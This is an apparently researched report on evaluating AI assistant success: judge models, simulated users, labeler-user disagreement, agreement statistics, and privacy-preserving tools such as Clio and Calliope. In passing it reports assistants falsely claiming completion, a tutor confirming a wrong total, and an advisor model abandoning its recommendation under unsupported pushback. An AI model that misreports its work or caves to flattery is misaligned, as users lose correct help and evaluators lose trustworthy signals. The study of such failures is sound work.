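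The judge can also reject many successful conversations even if few of those it accepts are failures. The published counts imply that it rejected about 80% of the failed conversations but accepted only about 53% of the successful ones. Its acceptance rate of about 40% would therefore underestimate the agents' true success rate, which was about 60%. Some of this strictness was deliberate, because the judge was supposed to give a low score to an agent that changed an order without asking for confirmation, even if the change was right.

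Whether a conversation ended normally was a much weaker signal. Of the 1,485 failed conversations, 96.5% ended normally, so the end-marker method would probably have missed most of them.

Overall, the judge ranked agents in nearly the same order as checked success did, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. When two agents' success rates were at least 10 points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher in only 2 of 211 pairs. When the rates were closer, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 50.0%), where chance would give 50%. Among the better half of the agents, 55% of pairs were this close, and a company choosing between two versions of its own agent will often face such a pair. Averaging the scores of four judges didn't help, since the average also got 27 pairs wrong.

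However, the judge may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. At one setting, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 87% of its conversations and GPT-5.5 in 84%, each with a standard error of about 3 points. The judge preferred GPT-5.5, which counts as an error, but a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 31% suggests that neither the judge nor a few hundred checked conversations can distinguish agents this similar.

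### Simulated customers and raters who were not the customers

*GAUGE* used simulated customers, which limits the result in two ways. The simulated customers may have behaved differently from real ones, and the panel judged the simulated customers' supposed experience rather than its own.

Measured success depends considerably on which model simulates the customer. When Bodhwani and colleagues switched the simulator to GPT-5.4, the same agents' success rate on the same tasks fell from 32% to 21%. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on the simulator.

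*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 user simulators with people. It recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to be polite, volunteer everything at once and rarely get annoyed. *GAUGE* avoided some of this by giving its simulated customers personalities, such as impatient, distracted or suspicious. These personalities lowered average success on the retail tasks from 47% to 27%, but they did not necessarily make the simulated customers more realistic.

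The same experiment offers the best available evidence on the second limitation, because the participants judged conversations they had taken part in. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check and about 67% of those that passed, calling the other 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. So people playing the customer were no better than *GAUGE*'s panel at distinguishing conversations that passed the check from those that failed.

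Either the participants or the check could be wrong. A participant can't see the database and may believe an agent that falsely says it has canceled an order. The check may also fail an agent that solved the problem in an unexpected way. Zhou and colleagues put more weight on the second explanation and argue that strict matching misses successes that people recognize.

A rough calculation suggests that participants' mistakes account for much of the gap. Out of 100 conversations, about 36 failed the check, and participants considered about 26 of those successful. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, the check wrongly failed 8 of 112 tasks, or about 7 in 100. If that rate applied here, faulty checks would explain 7 of the 26, and participants would have been wrong about the other 19. However, the audit covered a different agent and a later version of the benchmark, and the older version may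 well contain more errors.

Requests that a company must refuse could also weaken the link between satisfaction and success. If an airline's rules forbid a refund, an agent passes the check only by refusing the customer, who would be happier if it broke the rules. About 43% of the transcripts that *GAUGE*'s panel rated were airline conversations, so such cases may have contributed to the slightly negative correlation. In these cases, the customer's satisfaction may show better than the database whether their own need was met.

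The panel's raters had to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and their instructions included a warning that an agent can feel great without solving the problem, so it isn't surprising that their ratings failed to track the outcome. Asking "Did the agent do what the customer wanted?" might have produced a closer match, but Zhou and colleagues did ask about success, and their result suggests that it would not have helped much.

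*GAUGE* includes one comparison outside customer service, in math tutoring. The tutor's answer was wrong in 12 of the 31 conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10. In one of these, the problem was to count the total passes when 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then confirmed a total of 165 instead of 330. The conversation was rated 10 out of 10. So people can be satisfied with a wrong answer even when the information needed to catch the error is in the conversation.

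### Needs in PersonaChatBench

A passing test or a correct database record shows that the assistant completed the task, but the user may have wanted more. Deng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 20 models and 806 tasks in six areas, from coding to travel. In 43.8% of their coding conversations with a passing program, the assistant left a need at least partly unmet.

The researchers wrote down each simulated user's needs and the criteria for scoring them before any conversation began. A user who prefers plain language, for example, needs the assistant to explain an unfamiliar term when asked. Afterwards, a language model (usually GPT-6 Luna) judged whether each need applied to the conversation, whether the user had expressed it, and whether the assistant had had a chance to respond. It scored a need only if all three were true, giving 1 if the assistant met it, 0.5 if it partly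 met it and 0 if it did not. The conversation's score was the average of these scores.

If a user expressed four needs and the assistant met three and half-met the fourth, the conversation would score 87.5%. It would also count toward the 43.8%, because one need was partly unmet. This is how the figure can be so high even though the 20 models' average score for needs in coding was about 92%.

The rate also depends on who the users are. It was 22.3% for a professional who wanted detailed, carefully typed code, 64.9% for a learner who wanted examples first, and 66.7% for someone who wanted plain language. Nobody knows how common each kind of user is, and a different mix could produce almost any rate between 22% and 67%.

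Many of these needs concern how the assistant helps rather than what the user is trying to achieve. Someone who wanted a working program and got one without the examples they had asked for might still say their need was met, so the 43.8% probably overstates how often resolution failed. Other unmet needs are harder to dismiss. In customer service, users who doubted themselves had the highest average task score (78.7%) but the lowest score for needs (37.1%). They wanted the agent to check a fact against their account, and the agent could complete the request without doing so.

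An assistant can also meet the needs a user expresses without giving good help. In medical consultations, GPT-6 Sol met 98.5% of the needs that patients expressed but covered only 41.0% of the questions a good consultation should include, so it often failed to find out what patients hadn't thought to mention. In a financial conversation, GPT-6 Astra withdrew its recommendation after the client objected without offering any new facts. The conversation got full marks for meeting the client's needs, but its score for the quality of the advice fell from 64.8 to 53.4. An assistant can therefore raise its score for expressed needs by giving in, just as it can with satisfaction ratings.

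### Which gaps the studies establish

| Study | What it compared | What it establishes | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model's verdict and the evidence in the same transcript | Most coding sessions that look at least partly successful do not qualify as verified successes | How many of the unverified sessions failed |
| Baumann and colleagues | Success ratings and the code users kept | Users discard much of the code even though most sessions look successful | Whether the discarded code was bad or the kept code worked |
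| Bodhwani and colleagues | Outsiders' satisfaction and the database | A pleasant conversation can be no more likely than others to complete the task | How satisfied real customers would have been |
| Zhou and colleagues | Role-playing customers' verdicts and the database | People's belief that the task succeeded often conflicts with the record | How often the record was wrong |
| Deng and colleagues | Task results and expressed needs | Completing a task often leaves something the user asked for undone | How often this happens with real people, or whether they would mind |

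The evidence is strongest for the gap between satisfaction and completion, because panels, role-playing customers and model judges all missed failures that a database recorded. The evidence for the gap between completion and need is weaker because it comes from simulated users.

None of these studies followed real customers with problems of their own. An online store could do so by asking a random sample of customers whether the assistant had solved their problem, comparing the answers with its refund records, and asking the same people again a month later. The records would show which customers were satisfied at first but never got their refund, while only the answers would show which customers got a refund but had wanted a replacement.

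## When labelers and users disagree

Users' answers about whether their task was resolved often conflict with outside labelers' judgments. Hiring more labelers helps only if the new ones know something the first ones didn't. The table lists four causes of disagreement and shows where each would arise in the example conversation.

| Cause | In the example conversation | Would more labelers help? | Would better instructions help? |
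|---|---|---|---|
| The user knows context the labeler lacks | Only the user knows whether the remark about the job search was a request for a plan | No | Rarely, since the labeler needs the missing context |
| The labeler knows facts the user lacks | The user accepts the visa answer, and a labeler who knows the deadline rejects it | Only if they know the rule or look it up | Yes, if they require labelers to check |
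| The two hold different standards | The user finds the first letter too long, and the labeler thinks it is fine | They show how much standards vary | They can make labelers agree with each other, but not necessarily with the user |
| The label is ill defined | The letter is good and the visa answer is wrong, so "resolved" could mean either | No | Yes |

### Missing context and missing facts

Outsiders are poor at guessing what someone had in mind. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to submit their own social media posts and mark the emotions they had expressed. Six other people and five language models then labeled each of the 729 posts. For both people and models, agreement between the majority label and the author's own had a kappa between 0 and 0.45, depending on the emotion.

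Labelers who shared the author's age group, gender and race had an average F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for those who didn't and 0.40 for the models. Choosing labelers who resemble the user may therefore help slightly, but a post often leaves out what a reader needs to know, as does a message that says only that a job search is tiring.

Sometimes labelers lack context only because the evaluator did not show them the earlier messages. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had people judge replies from 40 conversations about movie recommendations. Labelers who saw none of the earlier messages rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no evidence that the replies were irrelevant. Agreement (kappa) was 0.53 for these labelers, 0.61 for those who saw part of the earlier conversation, and 0.70 for those who saw all of it.

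However, more context did not always help. When labelers judged whether a reply was useful to the user, kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68 when they saw part of the conversation, but fell to 0.56 when they saw all of it. For this question, the labelers also saw the user's next message, which was sometimes ambiguous. For example, a user might announce a plan to watch a movie that the reply had not mentioned.

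An automatic checker can lack context too. In one task in *PersonaCUABench*, a simulated older user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The user gave it 5 out of 5, but the checker recorded a failure because the original task required a sent offer. Stops that the user had asked for made up 11.2% of the cases in which an agent lost points on a request phrased by a simulated user. The checker needed the user's condition to score the task correctly, so a second checker with the same task description would have made the same mistake.

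When the labeler knows more than the user, adding labelers can make the result worse. Suppose one labeler in five knows the visa rule and the rest accept the assistant's answer. A single labeler has a 20% chance of marking the answer incorrect. For a majority of three labelers the chance falls to 10%, and for a majority of five to 6%, because the labelers who know the rule are usually outvoted. Having one person look up the deadline is better.

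An outside labeler who doesn't check the result lacks this advantage over the user. Bodhwani and colleagues recruited raters who saw only the messages, and these raters were as likely to be satisfied with failed tasks as with successful ones.

### Different standards and unclear labels

People with the same facts may still disagree about what counts as solved. For *DCH-2*, Zeng and Sakai (2021) collected 4,390 real conversations between customers and company helpdesks on the Chinese site Weibo and had 19 or 20 students label each one. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.30 on whether the problem had been solved and 0.21 on whether the customer was satisfied. In the researchers' earlier work, some labelers accepted a promise to fix a bug in the next software version as a solution and others did not.

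An evaluator could settle that case with a rule, such as counting a problem as solved only if the customer can use the product now. If the labelers then agree, the label's definition had been unclear. But a customer who was happy to wait for the next version may still disagree with all of them, because the customer has a different standard for what counts as solved. The rule makes the measurement consistent, but it doesn't prove that the customer was wrong to be satisfied.

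Other disagreements disappear once the label is better defined. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the two researchers disagreed mainly about chats without a concrete task, which a "no clear goal" label would have covered. In the example conversation, an evaluator can avoid a similar problem by scoring the letter and the visa question separately. OpenAI's labelers had a kappa of only 0.20 on interaction quality. They probably had several of these problems at once, since they had to judge satisfaction without seeing the assistant's replies.

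### When labelers agree with each other but not with users

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether discussion among labelers brings their ratings closer to the user's. Over 45 days, 51 users brought their own questions to 25 people who acted as search assistants, looking things up and replying by chat. This produced 1,131 usable Chinese conversations. Users rated their satisfaction with the replies and with the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine labelers, working in groups of three, then tried to rate conversations as the user would.

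The table shows how often the user's rating of a whole conversation matched the labelers' original ratings. The last column treats "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" as the same grade.

| Labelers' ratings | User's rating | All five grades | Top two grades merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | Same as theirs | 62% | 91% |
| Two agreed, one differed | Same as the majority | 48% | 68% |
| Two agreed, one differed | Same as the dissenter | 37% | 22% |
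| Two agreed, one differed | Different from both | 15% | 11% |

The labelers could usually tell whether a user was satisfied, but not how satisfied. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, so if most conversations went well, even 91% overstates how well the labelers judged satisfaction. When the labelers disagreed with each other, a majority vote often discarded the rating that matched the user's.

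Chu and colleagues then had the labelers reconsider the ratings they had disagreed on. Each labeler first reviewed them alone, then saw the others' ratings, and finally discussed whole conversations with the other two. Agreement among the labelers, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, rose from −0.13 to 0.18, 0.40 and finally 0.96. (The first value is probably so low because the calculation left out conversations on which all three had agreed from the start.) But the labelers' ratings came hardly any closer to the users'. The share that matched rose only from 33% to 35%, or from 62% to 63% with the top two grades merged.

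A cheaper alternative did slightly better, though most of the disagreement with users remained. One experienced labeler read the three labelers' written reasons and chose a final rating. This rating matched the user's 38% of the time, or 66% with the top grades merged.

Labelers agreed with users more often on single turns than on whole conversations. When all three labelers gave a turn the same rating, the user had given that rating 71% of the time, compared with 62% for conversations. A labeler who rates a conversation must also guess how much weight the user gave each part. There is no obvious rule to give labelers for this, because early turns best predicted the user's overall rating in this study, while other research has found that the last turn matters most.

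Chu and colleagues also examined 33 conversations in which users' and labelers' ratings differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. The reason was known in 25 cases, and in 13 of these it was the length of the replies. Eight users found the replies too short to be useful and three found them too long, while in two cases the labelers found them too short. The researchers attribute these gaps to differences in patience. But a user who says a reply is too short to contain enough useful information may not have got what they needed, and a labeler who doesn't need the information can easily overlook that.

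Most of the other reasons were less common. Two users disliked how slowly the assistant replied, one found its tone aggressive, and one said its information was out of date. A labeler reading the finished transcript could check whether the information was out of date, but would not experience the delays.

### What outsiders miss in social conversation

The gap is also large when people talk to a chatbot for its own sake. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, took 1,920 existing conversations in which people had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated it. For each conversation, they had three people who only read it answer the same questions. These readers agreed little with one another, with alpha ranging from 0.05 on politeness to 0.11 on overall quality, even though the researchers had rejected a quarter of the submitted work as careless or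 contradictory.

The participants' ratings showed that the chatbots differed in quality, that positive and negative situations led to different ratings, and that how a chatbot ranked depended on the kind of situation. The readers' ratings showed only that one chatbot differed from the rest. A developer who relied on the readers would not have learned that some chatbots coped better with happy users than with unhappy ones, or the reverse.

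GPT-4's ratings of individual conversations matched the participants' ratings more closely than the human readers' did, with a rank correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.32 for the readers. GPT-4 had received detailed instructions from an earlier project on approximating participants' ratings, which may explain part of its advantage. The participants were also acting out assigned situations, so the study doesn't show how well either method would detect whether a real need was met.

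Labelers still disagree with users when asked to imagine themselves as the user. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, gave labelers this instruction for 96 conversations. The correlation between users' and labelers' ratings of how much the user liked the conversation was 0.35 for chats about factual topics and 0.14 for chats about personal experiences. One user, who was excited about moving out west, rated the conversation 1 out of 5, while the three labelers gave it an average of 3.67.

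Averaging more labelers makes the outside view more stable without necessarily making it more like the user's. If r is the reliability of one labeler's ratings, the reliability of an average over k labelers is approximately

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For example, in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024), three researchers watched videos of 25 older adults talking with a robot and rated how much each person had enjoyed it. The reliability was 0.48 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of all three, as the formula predicts. With 20 raters it would be about 0.95. But the raters' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the participants' own reports, which was not statistically significant with so few participants.

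Two cases suggest different reasons for disagreement. One participant said they had seen UFOs, and the robot kept asking why they thought so. The participant asked to change the subject, fidgeted and looked toward the researchers, but later rated the conversation highly. Irfan and colleagues suspect that the participant wanted to please the researchers or was just glad to have talked to a robot, so the labelers may have been right about the experience. Another participant laughed off the robot's mistakes and seemed to enjoy the conversation, but gave it low scores. This person had been making practical requests and may have been rating the robot's usefulness, while the labelers rated the mood.

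### How much a user's history helps

If users have different standards, a judge given a user's standards should predict that user's ratings better. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, published in May 2026, tests this. Its data come from 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, who planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study with an assistant. The researchers assigned the tasks but told participants to follow their own needs and preferences. After each conversation, participants rated every reply from 1 to 5. Of the 8,060 replies, 84% received a 4 or 5, which counted as satisfied.

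A language model judged each reply using a summary of the user's profile and of their ratings in other kinds of task. For example, when judging travel conversations, it could use the user's ratings from recipe and gift tasks. The summary described what separated a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for this user. A final step adjusted the model's scores to match how generously the user had rated before.

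| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for finding dissatisfied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Generic judge, simple instructions | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Best generic judge on each measure | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Score of a similar reply the user had rated before | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The user's history clearly helped, but a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation in ratings. Much of the gain may come from knowing how harshly someone rates, since the third method reached 0.33 by reusing an old score, without judging the new reply. But that method was worse at finding replies that left users dissatisfied, so the full history must have given the judge some information about what each user disliked.

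The generic judge's main fault was missing unhappy users. In a smaller test on 20 participants, its F1 for replies that users were dissatisfied with was 0.05 without any history, meaning it found almost none of them. Adding the history raised F1 to 0.35, and adjusting for the user's rating habits raised it to 0.41. A company using the generic judge would conclude that nearly everyone was satisfied, and its list of failures would omit the replies it most needed to examine.

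A general assistant often has no rated history for a user, and the benchmark covers only planning tasks. Even a perfect prediction of a user's rating would reproduce the user's mistakes. A judge adjusted for how easily the user in the example conversation was pleased would give the wrong visa answer a higher probability of success.

### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Before looking for causes, an evaluator should check how much disagreement there really is. Kappa can suggest far more of it than a simple percentage does. Suppose two labelers each mark 90 of 100 conversations complete and agree on 84. They both mark 82 complete and both mark 2 as failures. In the other 16, one says complete and the other says failure. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so

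κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The table compares this with the earlier pair of labelers, who each marked 80 complete, and with a pair who each marked 50. Within each of the three pairs, the two labelers agree on 84 conversations. The last column shows Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share marked complete.

| Each labeler marks complete | Failures each finds | Failures both find | Kappa | AC1 |
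|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 42 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

As failures become rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises, even though percent agreement stays the same. The low kappa in the last row reflects a real disagreement about which conversations fail, which an AC1 of 0.80 would hide. Both labelers in that row mark about 90% of conversations as successes, but they agree on only 2 failures, when chance alone would produce 1. Their labels may be good enough to estimate a rough success rate, but they are nearly useless for deciding which conversations to fix.

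A kappa based on so few failures is also unstable. If the two labelers had shared 4 failures instead of 2, they would have agreed on 88 conversations and kappa would have been 0.33.

It is best to publish the percentage agreement, kappa and the number of failures both labelers found. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, a language-model judge agreed with people on 82.6% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.67. Kappa and AC1 were close because the labels were more balanced, with the judge and the people each passing about 60% of the items.

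### The case for the user and the case for an informed outsider

The main argument for the user's verdict is that resolution means meeting the user's need, and the user knows that need best. Outsiders may agree with each other only because they share the taste of people who didn't need the answer, as the labelers in Chu and colleagues' study apparently did after their discussion. If the user thinks the cover letter doesn't sound like them, it would be odd for a labeler to overrule them.

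But users can be wrong about facts, and they can give high ratings out of politeness. They also rate on different scales, so if an assistant attracts more demanding users, its average rating falls even when its replies are the same. An informed outsider can apply one standard to everyone, check claims, and consider people outside the conversation, such as the employer who would be hiring someone without a valid visa. These are good reasons to prefer an outsider's judgment on questions of fact or safety, but not to trust an outsider's guess about whether a reply was comforting.

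The most useful standard for resolution is probably what the user would say if they knew the relevant facts. The user asked about the visa form because they wanted to start work lawfully, so they would almost certainly take back their "ok thanks" if they learned the real deadline. Correcting the label in this case serves the user's own purpose. An evaluator can sometimes apply this standard directly by telling users what a check found and asking them again, much as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers.

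### A procedure for handling disagreement

1. **Decide whose verdict answers the question.** Use the user's to measure satisfaction or whether a letter suits them, and an expert's to measure accuracy. Resolution usually needs both.
2. **Collect both on the same conversations where possible.** Ask users right after the conversation, about a specific goal, and let labelers see everything the user saw.
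3. **Keep every label.** Record that three of five labelers said "met", not just that the majority did. Allow "can't tell" as an answer.
4. **Settle factual points by checking.** Look up the visa deadline instead of voting on it.
5. **Report the disagreement that remains.** Say how much there is and what it is about.

Keeping every label shows which conversations are hard to judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each item, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items. A language-model judge choosing between two labels matched the people's most common answer 93% of the time on those items, but about 76% of the time on items where only two of the five gave that answer. An evaluator who tests a judge only on clear cases will therefore overestimate how well it does on the rest.

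The "can't tell" option matters because a forced choice can be mistaken for knowledge. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. They answered "about the same" 22% of the time, while two language-model judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Agreement among the people was low (kappa = 0.19), so the models probably picked a winner more often than was justified.

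Suppose an evaluator follows the procedure for 200 conversations, each with one goal. The user and a labeler separately say whether the need was met.

| | Labeler says met | Labeler says not met |
|---|---|---|
| **User says met** | 130 | 30 |
| **User says not met** | 24 | 16 |

The success rate is 80% according to users and 77% according to labelers, but their verdicts differ in 54 conversations (27%), and kappa is only 0.20. The evaluator then examines all 54. Of the 30 that only the user called a success, 18 contain a factual error that defeated the user's purpose. Of the 24 that only the labeler called a success, 14 failed for a reason the transcript did not show, such as a letter addressed to the wrong kind of employer. These 32 count as failures. The other 22 stay in dispute because the user and labeler disagree about standards, such as how long a reply should be.

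The result is 130 successes (65%), 48 failures (24%) and 22 disputed conversations (11%). Depending on whose standards apply, the success rate is between 65% and 76%, below both original figures. The evaluator should also check a sample of the 130 conversations that the labeler and the user both called successes, since both can be wrong.

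## Measuring success without exposing private conversations

Settling disputed labels usually requires someone to read the conversations. Companies often can't allow that, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and employers. Many companies therefore use privacy-preserving analysis, in which models read the conversations and people see only totals for groups above a minimum size. This lets companies measure millions of conversations, but it also makes measurement mistakes harder to find.

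### How Clio works

Anthropic's system is the best documented. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*, and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It has five steps:

1. **Extract attributes.** A small model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. Ordinary software computes simple attributes, such as the number of turns.
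2. **Group similar conversations.** Another model converts each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the summaries into groups, each around a central point.
3. **Describe each group.** A larger model receives 50 summaries from the group and the 50 most similar ones from outside it. It writes a title and a two-sentence description of what sets the group apart.
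4. **Remove small or identifying groups.** Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model also reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. **Show only aggregates.** Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones. Analysts see titles, descriptions and totals, but no conversations.

Clio labels success in its first step, with one more question about each conversation. The answer comes from a short list, such as "succeeded" or "failed", so Clio only has to count the answers in each group. Appel and colleagues used this method to report that Claude succeeded at 78% of requests for help with everyday personal tasks and 61% of those about software development.

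The example conversation would probably end up in a group about job applications and count as a success. An analyst would see a slightly larger total but nothing about the visa. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries, the main problem they found was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out requests. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), about 10% of conversations in the Claude app cover several topics, and Clio assigns each to only one group.

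### What the accuracy and leakage tests cover

To test whether Clio finds the right topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations and matched each group with a topic, which put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Reviewers also read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate.

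These figures are not evidence that a success label is accurate. Anthropic warns against citing them to support judgments about Claude's behavior, which the original paper did not validate. Clio could group every conversation correctly and still report the wrong success rate for every group.

The researchers measured leakage by having a model rate the output of each stage for a sample of 5,000 conversations, from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counted as private. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no final description scored below 4. The model had correctly rated about 98% of 1,237 test examples, so it could have missed an occasional leak.

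That test measured accidental leaks. In 2026, Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from group descriptions it was about to publish. They could not identify anyone, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio extracted private details from synthetic medical chats, and argues that the audit did not rule out such attacks.

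Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response to the audit. That should improve privacy, but it will also hide more of the small groups where unusual failures might show up.

### Minimum group sizes

Companies set very different minimums.

| Published figures | Smallest group reported |
|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues (Anthropic), most breakdowns | 15 conversations and 5 accounts |
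| Appel and colleagues (Anthropic), groups of similar requests | 500 conversations and 250 accounts |
| Hicke and Tomlinson (Microsoft), Copilot use over time | More than 200 users |
| Chatterji and colleagues (OpenAI), ChatGPT use | 100 users |

Counting accounts as well as conversations matters because one person can have hundreds of conversations about the same private problem. The higher minimum for request groups makes sense because a written description can reveal more than a number in a fixed category.

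A group large enough to protect privacy may still be too small for a reliable success rate. If 10 of 15 conversations succeed, the rate is 67%, with a sampling error of about 24 points either way. With 500 conversations and the same success rate, the error is about 4 points. For some comparisons between tasks, Appel and colleagues included only tasks with at least 100 conversations.

Other safeguards limit what outsiders can learn. Before analysis, Microsoft's software removed details such as email addresses and financial information from the Copilot conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson also reported Copilot's completion rates only as differences, for example from the rate for users who were active on a single day. Readers can therefore see that frequent users had higher completion rates, but not the rates themselves.

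Minimum group sizes don't fully prevent readers from working out what a company left out. If a table covers 100 conversations and shows that 70 succeeded and 29 partly succeeded, readers can infer that the remaining one failed. Anthropic gives a similar example in its appendix, and counts such an inference as a privacy violation only if it exposes an identifiable person, small group or organization.

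### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single conversation from the published results, whatever else they know. It does this by adding random noise, so that the results would have been almost as likely without that conversation. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible results, an analysis M must satisfy

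Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Apart from δ, including a conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and up to 7.4 times as likely if ε is 2.

*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues at Google, 2026) applies this to collections of text such as chatbot logs. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. The system counts how many conversations contain each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and discards keywords whose noisy count is too low. Another model call proposes topics from the remaining keywords, without access to the conversations. The system then sorts the conversations into these topics, but it can publish only the topics and noisy totals, not the topic assigned to each conversation.

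Suppose each conversation contributes at most five keywords, ε is 2 and δ is one in a million. *Calliope*'s formula then keeps a keyword only if its noisy count is above 44. The noise usually changes a count by only a few, so a patient's name that appears in one conversation has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. A keyword that 100 conversations contribute will be kept.

Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich descriptions. *Calliope* avoids this problem by generating its descriptions from keywords that are already protected. Its guarantee holds even if a model fails to omit names when instructed, whereas Clio's privacy protection depends partly on models following such instructions.

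An earlier system, *Urania* (2025), also offered a formal privacy guarantee for summaries of chatbot queries, but relied on a private form of clustering. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, *Urania*'s results worsened quickly as the privacy settings became stricter. *Calliope* instead loses detail, producing broader topics when few keywords survive and having the model suggest topics from general knowledge when none do.

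Cohen and colleagues prove a privacy guarantee for each conversation rather than for each person. If somebody discusses an illness in 20 conversations, the ε for all of them together can be 20 times as large. The method can guarantee privacy for each person instead, but the evaluator then has to limit how much each person contributes or add more noise.

*Calliope* looks for topics and doesn't measure success, but an evaluator could add noise to success counts in the same way. With an ε of 0.1, the noise typically changes a count by about 14. That would shift the success rate by about 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 conversations and by 14 points in a group of 100. The noise doesn't correct wrong labels, so a differentially private success rate can be safe to publish but very inaccurate.

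### Validating labels on other conversations

An evaluator can calculate how much error the noise adds, but finding out how many labels are wrong is much harder when nobody can read the labeled conversations.

Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that poorly worded questions put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch. The researchers had first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question because it suspected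 the wording had made them misleading.

If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and has no option for "nothing", Claude will name a problem even when there wasn't one. Anthropic warns that Claude may call a correct answer "overconfident" merely because the answer contains no hedging. Anyone who read a few of the conversations would notice the mistake, but someone who saw only the total might report a serious problem.

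Evaluators who can't read ordinary conversations have three main substitutes. One is conversations that users have rated, which Appel and colleagues used to check their success labels for the Claude app. People who rate a conversation may be more likely to complain during it, which makes failures easier to detect. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the failures that users complain about and 40% of the rest. It will find 70% of all failures in a rated sample where users complained about three quarters of them, but only 44% in ordinary traffic if users complain about a tenth of them there.

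Public data such as WildChat is another substitute. WildChat's users shared their conversations in return for free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. Hicke and Tomlinson found that these users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users, who were active on at least 26 days in six months. On a measure of difference in subject mix, where 0 means no difference, WildChat scored 0.19 against the heaviest Copilot users and 0.28 against the lightest.

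Even among people who used WildChat on only a few days, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for the corresponding Copilot users, and programming made up 14.5%, compared with 5.1%. WildChat also contains many prompts that look program-generated and repeat the same template for tasks such as translation. These became so common later in the data that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onward from their main analysis.

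The different mix of requests can change how accurate a classifier appears. By the end of the period studied, 55.3% of WildChat conversations asked for new text and 16.6% for a simple fact, while 11.6% of Copilot conversations asked for new text and 49.2% for a simple fact. Suppose a classifier agrees with people on 90% of requests for text, 70% of simple factual questions and 80% of everything else. It would agree with people on 84% of WildChat conversations overall but only 76% of Copilot conversations.

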